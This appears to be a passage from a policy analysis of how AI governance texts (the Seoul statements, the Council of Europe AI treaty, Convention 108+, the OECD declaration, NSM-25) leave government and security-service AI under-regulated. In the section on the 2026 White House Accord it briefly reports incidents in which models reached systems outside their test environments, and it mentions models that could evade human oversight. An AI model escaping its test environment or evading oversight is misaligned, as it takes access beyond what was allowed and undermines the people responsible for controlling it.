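Governments agreed on three texts of their own at Seoul, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement.

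Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together to define when risks become severe. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit ended without agreed thresholds.

In their statement, the ministers accept a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models". The leaders' declaration and its annex use almost the same phrase. A model that an intelligence agency trained for its own use would be neither on sale nor open to the public, so these passages would not cover it. If the drafters had assumed that governments had no such models, they would not have needed the qualification.

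The drafters may have chosen the phrase with commercial products in mind, since governments had set up their AI safety institutes mainly to test products that companies were about to release. They may also have wanted to leave out experimental models in university laboratories. The texts do not explain the wording, so it is only moderate evidence that governments meant to protect their own projects.

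One passage has no such limit. The ministers recognise an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that are developed in their jurisdictions and could pose severe risks. Read literally, this includes a defence ministry's model. But a government can promote evaluations without agreeing to let outsiders test its own systems.

The ministers' examples of severe risk also leave out states. The ministers describe a model that could help "non-state actors" make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. They affirm the importance of the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, but do not mention a government using AI in its own weapons programme. The statement's examples of AI in the public sector are administration, welfare, education and healthcare.

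The choice of ministers may explain some of this. Donelan and her South Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-ho, were responsible for science and technology and had no authority over armies or intelligence services. A promise about military models would have required the consent of colleagues who were not running the summit.

### When a government receives the model

The indirect benefit to governments depends on whether a company's promise still applies once a government has its model. The Commitments concern how companies "develop and deploy their frontier AI models". Supplying a model to a defence ministry is presumably deployment, so a company should assess the risks beforehand, considering the context of deployment and "foreseeable use and misuse".

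How much protection remains after that depends on who runs the model. If the company hosts it and the ministry sends in questions, the company can still watch for dangerous requests and withdraw access. If the ministry runs a copy on its own classified network, the company may be unable to see how it is used. If the ministry retrains a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, the company's promise covers little more than its original decision to release them. The Commitments do not require companies to impose any conditions on customers, and they do not bind a ministry that changes a model.

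Companies' own frameworks can also treat some customers differently. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, let the company consider giving "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards, provided that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The provision did not single out governments, but a security agency would be an obvious candidate. Such an exception can be reasonable, since an agency that defends against biological attacks may need answers that a public chatbot should refuse, but it could leave the government with a less restricted model than the public uses.

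### The company pledge after Seoul

The most demanding promise made at Seoul, not to develop a model whose risks are too high, has since come into doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that a critical public statement organised that November by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety cited the decision. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but its promise not to develop or deploy such a model applies whatever competitors do. A company that will not pause alone can hardly keep that promise. Companies seem to face much the same dilemma as rival states.

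Governments have nevertheless continued to use company pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects part of the text with incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments.

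The Accord has four layers of controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the underlying principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

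All four layers apply to companies, and none places a duty on the government's own AI. The Seoul Commitments have the same gap, but it is more striking here because a head of government signed the document himself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump had launched America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services, that morning. The administration had covered national-security AI in a separate directive in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that directive says that eight AI companies had agreed to put their technology on the military's classified networks.

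The Accord creates no legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

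British institutions have recently taken a similar approach. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten principles after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. Their signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

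Governments have meanwhile gained more access to companies' models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US Commerce Department centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A voluntary federal review framework followed under an executive order of 2 June, but the government kept the framework's text confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked Trump to publish it. Officials can therefore learn more about companies' AI than they could in 2024, but the public has no comparable way to see how the government uses its access.

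### State projects and the missing promise

If governments were left out only because they did not build frontier AI, their position should change once they start to build it. By December 2026, no government was publicly known to have trained a model that matched the leading companies' best. TII released Falcon 180B in 2023, when it was one of the strongest openly available models, and Swiss public institutions released the open model Apertus in 2025. Neither matched the best commercial models of its time, so the explanation's premise that governments do not build frontier AI still seems to hold.

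Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the US Department of Energy is using its national laboratories' data and supercomputers to build an AI platform for science and security. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department, which also asked for ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". The project shows that even a government with some of the world's fastest supercomputers turns to companies for AI. But if the department commissioned a model and a national laboratory trained and ran it, there might be no company responsible for deploying it, in which case neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Accord would apply.

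Each government at Seoul could have promised that any frontier model it later trained or commissioned would meet the standards it was asking of companies. A government with no such model would have given up nothing at the time. The idea may not have occurred to anyone, or the technology ministers may have lacked the authority to agree to it. Some governments may also have wanted to keep their options open. The company explanation accounts well for why the organisers approached companies first, but not for why governments promised nothing about themselves.

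This explanation also applies only to building AI. Governments were already using AI for defence and intelligence in 2024, and a user can promise to test a system or keep a person in charge of it, no matter who built it. The Political Declaration asks states to make such promises, including for software they buy.

The Framework Convention supports the same conclusion. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit began. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had wanted the treaty to focus on governments, also took part in the summit. They were evidently willing to accept rules for governments in one forum and seek promises from companies in the other, but neither text placed a firm duty on their security services.

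## The case for covering state AI with narrow exceptions

The main critics of the exclusions accept that intelligence services need secrecy and some special treatment, but object to exempting the whole field of national security from the rules. They argue that states should be able to restrict particular duties on national-security grounds, but only by law and only as far as necessary. A service could then refuse to tell people it is watching them, but it would still have to test its software for errors.

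*Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022) covers military uses and cross-border policing as well as national security. Korff, a professor of international law, wrote it when the AI Act and the Framework Convention were still drafts.

### The argument from human-rights law

The Conference of International NGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, set out the legal argument in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* in September 2023. The paper starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify. That convention handles national security with limitation clauses, and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights takes a similar approach. National courts have some discretion in weighing security against rights, but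 CINGO argues that this does not permit blanket exceptions, and that an AI treaty covering the same rights should therefore also apply to security work.

Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, records CINGO's further argument that a security loophole in this treaty alone makes no sense, because the treaty creates no new rights and only adapts existing ones to AI. But if the treaty added nothing, leaving security out would do people little harm, because the older treaties would still protect them. The critics have a stronger argument when they point to what the treaty adds, such as the duty to assess an AI system's risks repeatedly.

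CINGO also anticipated the reply that the European Convention would bind security services anyway. The Convention does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, and the AI treaty is open to countries around the world. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's web page *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), campaigners also warned that a security exemption could help authoritarian governments. American officials reportedly made much the same point in the talks.

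CINGO offered the negotiators two solutions. The treaty could leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would weigh it against rights case by case. Or it could mention security only as a ground for restrictions that are clearly established by law, necessary and proportionate. ECNL, which represented CINGO on the negotiating committee, says seven other observers endorsed the position, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials.

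The EU had already rejected both solutions. A Council of the European Union (2022) paper on the EU's negotiating mandate objected to the first draft addressing national security at all, because the AI Act excluded it. The EU and CINGO could both have asked for a treaty that did not address national security, but CINGO wanted that omission so that the treaty would apply to security services, while the EU wanted those services excluded.

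### The necessity and proportionality test

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025), written for its data-protection convention, give legislators a series of questions for deciding whether an exception is "necessary and proportionate."

The restriction must be authorised by a law that the public can read and that is detailed enough for people to foresee how it could affect them. An order that only the agency has seen would not meet this requirement, although the agency may keep some of its operational safeguards secret. The restriction must also respect the essence of the right. For example, an agency may temporarily refuse someone access to their file, but the law should not let it refuse permanently regardless of the circumstances.

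The legislator then applies three steps:

1. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing a terrorist attack.
2. It must be necessary, which means essential to that aim and not merely convenient. If a less intrusive measure would work as well, the restriction fails.
3. It must be proportionate, so that the harm to people's rights is not excessive compared with the benefit. The harm includes effects on people whom the measure was never meant to reach.

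### One surveillance system under two clauses

Suppose an intelligence service uses AI to pick people to watch. The system scores the travel, payment and phone records of five million residents, 100 of whom are planning violence. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly picks one in every thousand of the others, or about 5,000 people. Fewer than 2% of the people it picks are planning violence. These numbers are invented, but any search for a very rare kind of person tends to produce many false alarms.

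Under an opt-out clause like Article 3(2) of the Framework Convention, the government mainly has to decide whether the system relates to the protection of national security. It plainly does, so the government may set aside all of the treaty's duties. The treaty would then not require the service to find out that its list contains 5,000 innocent people.

Under a limitation clause, the service has to justify each restriction separately. The table shows how a careful reviewer might apply such a clause.

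| Duty in the treaty | Under the opt-out clause | Under a limitation clause |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks to human rights, repeatedly | No duty | The duty stays. The service can classify the assessment, but secrecy is no reason to skip it |
| Respect equality and non-discrimination | No duty | The duty stays. The service must check, for instance, whether the system picks one ethnic group too often |
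| Give people enough information to challenge a decision | No duty | The service may withhold it while telling people would warn the 90. It needs a new reason once it has cleared someone |
| Let people complain to a competent authority | No duty | The duty stays. An authority with security clearance can investigate without confirming who is on the list |
| Have an effective body oversee compliance | No duty | The duty stays, though the body may have to keep its findings secret |

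The service would win some of these arguments. Telling everyone on the list would defeat its purpose, and no milder measure would avoid that. How much the service must do for the other 5,000 people depends on how intrusive the surveillance is. A long period of secrecy may be proportionate if an officer only reads someone's file for ten minutes, but never telling them is much harder to justify if the service taps their phone for a year.

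A limitation clause would allow the system but require the service to measure and record the system's errors, and someone outside the service could ask to see the results.

### Appeals before the final meeting

ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators* reproduces a letter that about fifty organisations and a number of academics signed shortly before the last drafting meeting, held in March 2024. The signatories wrote that "nothing justifies the unconditional waiving of the safeguards" that usually apply to security and defence. They included Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union and Liberty, as well as Korff and Vogiatzoglou, whose analyses of the exclusions other critics have relied on.

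The letter proposed no treaty language. Global Partners Digital, an observer in the talks, had been more specific a year earlier. In *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), it asked for the defence exclusion to be either deleted or reworded to omit any mention of national defence and leave interpretation to the appropriate bodies.

Some official bodies agreed with the critics. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights said that any exemption from the treaty's scope should be based on law, necessary and proportionate. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) told the committee's final meeting that security uses of AI could affect freedom of movement, assembly and expression, and that the treaty should cover these uses. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), the committee took note of the statement and approved the text.

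European data-protection authorities gave critics of the national-security exclusion less support. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the treaty could be "a missed opportunity", but the EDPS (2024) statement criticises vague duties, the treatment of private companies and the lack of outright bans, and does not mention the national-security clause. The omission may be because the Supervisor took part in the talks as a member of the EU's delegation, and the EU wanted the exclusion.

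### The Parliamentary Assembly's amendments

The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives a nonbinding opinion on draft treaties before the governments adopt them. Its rapporteur on the AI treaty was Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member who had attended several of the committee's plenary meetings but could not enter the closed drafting group.

Ævarsdóttir was ready to compromise on private companies but wrote that she could not accept "a full exemption of national security". She argued that the Council of Europe's powers over national security are not limited in the way its powers over defence are. Even for defence, human-rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights. She added that the clause's reference to international law did not change the nature of the exemption, and that governments would not have to report on when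 they used the exemption.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) adopts two amendments on the subject. One deletes Article 3(4), the exclusion for defence. The other rewrites Article 3(2) so that a party "may restrict the application of the provisions" where its AI activities are "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The activities must also comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* gives the vote on 18 April 2024 as 66 to 0, in an Assembly of about 300 seats.

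Ævarsdóttir's wording is weaker than the reasoning behind it. She adapted it from option C of December 2023 and kept that option's weaknesses on necessity and proportionality. She suggested setting out the full test in the explanatory report, but that report does not bind states as the treaty does. She also removed "essential", which loosened the clause further. CINGO's second solution would have protected people better.

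The Assembly also went further than it needed to when it deleted the defence exclusion. In a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, it had named the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the right forum for regulating such weapons. It could have covered a defence ministry's surveillance and personnel software while leaving weapons to that forum.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 without either amendment. In its announcement, which CAIDP reproduces, the Council of Europe said that parties "will be obliged to ensure" that their security activities respect international law. This overstated the clause, since the treaty contains only an "understanding" to that effect. In EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), ECNL listed the security exemption among the treaty's significant flaws.

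### Convention 108+

Governments might never have accepted the critics' wording. The closest test is another Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108, which has protected personal data since the 1980s. The original version lets a state exclude whole categories of data processing by sending a declaration to the Secretary General. A 2018 protocol removes that option, and the modernised treaty, Convention 108+, applies to all public and private processing of personal data except what people do for purely personal or household purposes. Six years after adopting that protocol, the Council of Europe put an opt-out into its AI treaty that states can use without a declaration.

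Article 11 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) has two layers of exceptions that matter for security services. Its first paragraph lets a state restrict certain duties for national security, defence and other public purposes. These duties include telling people about the processing, giving them access to their data and explaining the reasoning behind a result. A state may also restrict a person's right to have their views considered before a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. Each exception must pass the full test in the guidelines.

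The third paragraph adds exceptions that apply only to security and defence. A state may keep the treaty's international committee from evaluating its rules in these areas, and may limit the data-protection authority's powers to investigate, issue decisions and go to court. These exceptions must also be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and the state must still provide "independent and effective review and supervision" under its own law.

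For the surveillance system, Article 11 would let the service keep the list and its scoring method secret. The service would still have to process data proportionately, add safeguards for sensitive data such as political opinions, and examine the likely impact on people's rights before it started. People whose rights it violated would need some remedy. But Convention 108+ covers only personal data, so it usually wouldn't cover software that finds tanks in satellite images.

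Specialists disagree about how strict the rules in Convention 108+ are. Dutch intelligence overseers (CTIVD, 2021) read the treaty as requiring supervision of the entire security domain, so a state could not exempt particular agencies or foreign operations, or protect only its own citizens. But Wetzling and Dietrich (2021), in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, written at the Council of Europe's invitation, found many of the treaty's exceptions too broad and inconsistent with its other parts. A government could ratify the treaty and still leave its security services considerable freedom.

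Ratification has been slow. In 2018 the Committee of Ministers urged states to bring the protocol into force within three years. It needs 38 ratifications, and the Council of Europe counted 31 by September 2024. Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the 34th (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026), so the modernised treaty was still not in force more than seven years after it opened for signature. At the pace of the 20 months between September 2024 and May 2026, the last four ratifications would take more than two years.

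The security rules may be part of the reason, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of other causes. The Council of Europe's 2025 guidelines acknowledge that states may have had difficulty writing the exceptions into national law, often because they had to amend other laws too. The guidelines do not single out intelligence services as the obstacle.

### The OECD declaration

The second precedent comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. On 14 December 2022, its 38 members and the EU adopted the *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities*, the first intergovernmental agreement on common safeguards for such access. The declaration covers access by both police and national-security agencies.

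*Gentlemen’s Rules for Reading Each Other’s Mail* (Propp, 2023) describes two years of talks among security and law-enforcement officials. They agreed on seven principles, each of which leaves considerable room for national differences.

| Principle | What the governments declare | Room left to each government |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding rules set the purposes, limits and safeguards | Executive orders count as well as statutes |
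| Legitimate aims | Access is not excessive, and its purpose is never to suppress dissent | "Reasonableness" appears beside necessity and proportionality |
| Approvals | More serious intrusions need stricter prior approval | Some access needs no prior approval |
| Data handling | Only authorised staff handle the data, and agencies keep it no longer than the law allows | No common time limit |
| Transparency | The public can read the general rules, and oversight bodies report publicly | Agencies notify individuals only "where applicable" |
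| Oversight | Effective and impartial bodies can investigate and audit | Internal compliance offices count among these bodies |
| Redress | People have judicial and non-judicial remedies | A government may decline to say whether it broke the rules |

According to Propp, the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data-protection authorities, called in October 2021 for statutory access rules, a test of necessity and proportionality, and independent oversight. The final text is looser on all three points.

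The declaration is not legally binding, and the governments describe its principles as reflecting "existing laws and practices", so they could sign without changing anything. The principles are also subject to each country's own legal framework. A government that departed from them would face criticism, but no court could enforce them.

The principles also omit some of the ways agencies obtain data. In mid-2021 the talks broke down for a time, mainly because the United States and the EU disagreed about "direct access", in which an agency secretly obtains data abroad without the company's knowledge. Propp concludes that the final text leaves it out. The governments also noted calls to address data that agencies buy or find in public, but went no further. The principles would therefore apply if the service in the example ordered airlines to hand over their records, but apparently not if it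 tapped a foreign cable or bought location data from a broker.

Even so, the declaration suggests that governments are sometimes willing to discuss shared rules for security agencies. France endorsed it, as did the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and six of the eight governments that had backed France over the AI Act's exclusion. They had a commercial reason, because European courts and regulators had made it harder for companies to send personal data to the United States, and common safeguards could help restore trust. Intelligence agencies' use of AI has so far created no comparable problem for trade.

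### Secrecy and operational risk

Governments can reply that any outside rule endangers secrets. Even a general public law reveals something. If people know that payment records feed the surveillance system, those planning violence may use cash. Each additional overseer could also leak. These are good reasons to restrict publication and to limit oversight to a few cleared officials, but they do not explain why the service should be free to skip a risk assessment that only its own staff and those officials would read.

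Operational risk is a more serious objection. A service that retrains its system every week can't wait months for each version to be assessed and approved. Officers may also avoid a useful tool if they fear that a court will later find its use disproportionate. A limitation clause can allow for emergencies, as the OECD declaration does for approvals, but someone still has to decide what counts as an emergency.

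British practice suggests that the burden is manageable for at least some intelligence work. The UK government's *Data Protection Act 2018 National Security Certificates Guidance* describes separate data-protection rules for the intelligence services. Under the government's *Bulk personal dataset (BPD) overseas sharing handling arrangements*, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ may share large collections of personal data abroad only when this is necessary and proportionate for their statutory functions. The law also lets senior ministers sign national-security certificates in support of exemptions, so the rules are flexible. These rules show that a large intelligence community can work under a test of necessity and proportionality at home, but its government might still reject the same test in a treaty that it could not amend alone.

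The objection is stronger for combat, where any delay helps the enemy. That is a reason to treat weapons separately, which the critics did not do in their broad demand to cover defence.

### Signatures and ratifications

The remaining objections are that a treaty covering security services might attract fewer signatories, and that those that signed might take years to change their laws. The record of Convention 108+ supports the worry about delay.

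But the exclusion was evidently not enough to make ratification of the Framework Convention fast. More than two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, and it needs five parties to enter into force. Convention 108+ covers security services, and 34 states have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that the 34th, Moldova, did so on the same day the EU ratified the Framework Convention. Convention 108+ would have been in force long ago if it, too, needed only five parties.

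The comparison has limits. Convention 108+ has had six more years to collect ratifications, and it updates a treaty that its parties had already joined. Many of them had to follow the EU's similar data-protection rules anyway. The EU joined the Framework Convention as a bloc, so that treaty's count would be low even if support were strong.

Convention 108+ also does not show what the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel would accept, because none of them belongs to Convention 108. All four endorsed the OECD principles, but those are voluntary. The precedents therefore suggest that binding rules with broad exceptions are achievable among European states, but they are much weaker evidence about the wider membership that the Framework Convention's negotiators wanted.

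The reply about membership is most convincing for the EU. If the Framework Convention had covered security services, each EU member state would probably have had to ratify that part through its own parliament, and the convention might have had no ratifications by the end of 2026.

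## Whether other law already covers the excluded AI

Defenders of the exclusions argue that other law still applies to AI left out of a treaty. An army that uses AI to choose targets must obey the law of armed conflict, an intelligence service must respect human rights, and both must follow national rules. Critics reply that these older rules leave gaps. How far other law covers the excluded AI depends on the body of law and on whether a system is already in use or a state is still building it.

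### The consistency condition

Article 3(2) of the Framework Convention lets a party exclude its security AI on the "understanding" that the activity respects applicable international law and the party's own democratic institutions. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe presents this consistency condition as a firm obligation, writing that security activities "must nevertheless be conducted" in line with international law. Activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, "as applicable", be necessary and proportionate.

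This condition resembles the limitation clause that critics wanted, but the word "applicable" restricts it to obligations a party already has. The explanatory report gives four examples of treaties that cover national security: the European and American conventions on human rights and the UN's two main human rights covenants. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, so the condition covers its obligations under that covenant but does not bind it to the European Convention.

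The draft explanatory report that the Council of Europe sent to its Parliamentary Assembly in March 2024 states more generally that no provision of the treaty is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". Article 21 also rules out any reading of the treaty that would reduce existing rights. The parties would have had the same obligations even if the condition had not mentioned international law.

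Few treaties require a security service to respect democratic institutions, so this part of the condition looks more like a new duty. But the explanatory report describes these institutions "as provided for in their domestic legislation", so a service that obeyed its own country's law and international law would probably satisfy the condition. The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) has no such condition, and the explanatory report notes only that international law may still cover defence AI.

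The treaty could still influence security services indirectly. Stoyanova argues that its principles, such as transparency and risk management, could guide the development of human-rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties, so it might hold that the right to privacy requires an intelligence service to assess its AI for risks. The government concerned would object that states had deliberately kept such services out of the AI treaty. That is a good objection to reading the treaty's detailed duties into the right to privacy, but the Court could reach a similar result from the European Convention alone.

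### What the Conference of the Parties could do

Suppose one party uses AI to identify journalists' sources and calls this national security, while another party thinks it violates human-rights law. The second party could raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body of government representatives.

Under Article 23, the conference may make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. It could recommend a narrow reading of "national security interests", for example, and the parties should take such a recommendation into account in good faith. It could also help the two governments settle their dispute, if both agreed. But it cannot demand documents, inspect a system or issue a binding decision, and the journalists would have no right to complain to it.

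Governments could also limit the conference's work through its rules of procedure. They must adopt these by consensus, so a single state could block rules that provided for discussion of security services. Even getting a meeting could be hard, because although Article 23 lets the Secretary General convene one whenever necessary, according to the explanatory report this requires a request from a majority of the parties or from the Committee of Ministers.

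The conference could therefore discuss an alleged breach but not investigate it. It does not exist yet, because the treaty is not in force.

### Human-rights law and *Big Brother Watch*

The European Convention on Human Rights is the defenders' best example because the European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments under it. The court's leading case on mass surveillance is the Grand Chamber's 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

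The case followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American and British surveillance. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, civil-liberties organisations lodged complaints between 2013 and 2015 that the agencies had probably intercepted some of their communications. A British law of 2000 let a minister issue a warrant for intercepting international communications in bulk. The warrant named no person or premises, and the law set no limit on the number of messages. The British intelligence service appeared to collect everything that passed along the cables it had chosen.

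The Court divided bulk interception into four stages, which become more intrusive as they proceed:

1. The service intercepts communications and stores them for a time.
2. It searches them, mostly automatically, with "selectors" such as an email address, or with more complex queries.
3. Analysts read what the search has found.
4. The service keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with other services.

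The judges held that states may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". The intelligence service must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, knowing its purpose and the types of selector involved. An independent authority must then supervise every stage, using detailed records, and another independent review must be possible afterwards. The service must also record its justification for searching for a known person and approve the search internally beforehand.

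The service need not tell people that it has intercepted their messages. But anyone who suspects this must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the service to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material.

The European Court of Human Rights found three failings in the British interception system. No independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not identify the categories of selector, and the service could use selectors linked to individuals without prior internal approval. The Court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material, but it accepted the safeguards on receiving intelligence from foreign services.

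The applicants waited between six and eight years for this ruling. SCL's *European Court of Human Rights holds UK surveillance regime contrary to the* notes that Parliament had by then replaced the 2000 law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve bulk warrants. The delay makes the Court a poor check on any particular AI system, which a service might replace several times in eight years, but the Court's standards still constrain later laws.

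### How far the safeguards reach AI

The case was not about AI, but the campaign group Access Now raised it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its submission, the group argued that machine learning had made large data sets more invasive because algorithms can draw inferences from them. The Court's own reasoning could also apply to AI, because the Court describes the search stage as mostly automated and holds that automatic processing of personal data increases the need for safeguards.

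In the earlier example, an intelligence service's scoring system wrongly picks about 5,000 people. If the service used intercepted messages, it would need independent authorisation and supervision, and people who suspected surveillance could complain. The defenders are right that an exclusion from the AI treaty would change none of this.

But the Court designed its safeguards for searches that people write. An official can tell the authorising body that a search will use email addresses or phone numbers. A model that has learned to recognise suspicious patterns may have no list of search terms to disclose, and "pattern analysis" would be too vague a category to be much use. Similarly, the stricter rules for named people apply when an analyst begins with a known person, but the scoring system produces the names at the end. A supervisor could treat each high score as a selector linked to an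 individual, but the judgment does not settle this.

The Court's eight criteria for national law also do not include the accuracy of the search. They cover matters such as the grounds for interception, time limits, sharing and supervision. Proportionality may require some testing indirectly, because a service would struggle to show that wrongly selecting 5,000 people is proportionate if it has never counted its errors. A court would have to develop that argument, whereas Article 16 of the AI treaty already provides for testing before first use where appropriate.

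The Convention also matters little for AI that does not affect individuals' rights until something goes wrong. For example, it has little bearing on a model that finds tanks in satellite images until a mistaken strike kills someone. War does not automatically suspend the Convention. Babická and Giacomin point out that Article 15 lets states depart from some of the Convention's rules in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the Convention did not cover defence. In EU countries, the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings also protect data that governments make telecoms companies store or hand over.

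The argument from human-rights law is much weaker outside Europe because, as CINGO objected, the European Convention does not bind non-European states. The UN covenant on civil and political rights binds the United States, Canada and Japan and protects privacy against unlawful or arbitrary interference. But its monitoring committee cannot issue binding judgments, and neither the United States nor Japan lets individuals complain to the committee. The United States also maintains that the covenant does not apply to its conduct abroad, where much of its surveillance takes place.

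### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The law of armed conflict applies to AI as it does to any other technology. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to spare civilians and avoid attacks that would cause them excessive harm. An officer who orders an unlawful strike is still responsible for it even if software recommended it.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. A weapon that could not be aimed at a specific military target, for example, would fail this review.

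The state carries out this review itself. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers conduct it, while Sweden uses a delegation that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts. Article 36 does not require the state to publish or share the result. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but only about twenty are known to have a regular review procedure. Others may conduct reviews in secret or as particular purchases require. The United States, India and Israel are not parties. However, the Pentagon has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since the 1970s, and the Political Declaration also calls for them.

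A serious review of an AI weapon depends on testing, though Article 36 does not mention it. Suppose an army wants a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. To judge whether the drone can tell these from buses, the army's lawyers need test results from places like those where it expects to use the drone. Results from a desert range would be weak evidence of how the drone would perform in a crowded city. If an engineer later retrains the model, the earlier results may no longer hold, and the lawyers have to decide whether the change amounts to a new weapon.

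Much military AI may never undergo an Article 36 review. A program that translates intercepted calls is not a weapon, and a state could reasonably treat it as outside Article 36. A program that ranks buildings as possible targets is a harder case because, although it doesn't fire anything, commanders may rely on it so heavily that it becomes part of their method of attack. Many lawyers would favour a review for that reason, but the state decides whether to conduct one.

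Article 36 suits a general-purpose model even less well. A defence ministry might use the same model to summarise contracts, write code and suggest targets, so its lawyers would have no single expected use to assess. They could review the targeting application once someone had built it. But that review would not cover whether the underlying model could also help users make a pathogen or break into a power grid, because Article 36 concerns whether a means of warfare is legal, not the general hazards of a technology.

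### The American rules of 2024

National rules can be more detailed than treaties, and US rules for defence and intelligence AI were among the most detailed. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) applied to AI in national security systems across the government, including systems that agencies bought.

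The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also barred them from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff in charge. Some of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

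"High-impact" uses were allowed under conditions. They included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics, and deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight. Before such a use, an agency had to:

- compare the expected benefits with the risks, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh them;
- check the quality of the data;
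- test the system in realistic conditions, and not use it if the risks remained too high;
- obtain, where practicable, an evaluation from someone not directly involved in developing it;
- look for unlawful discrimination and for differences in performance between demographic groups;
- train its operators and make particular people accountable.

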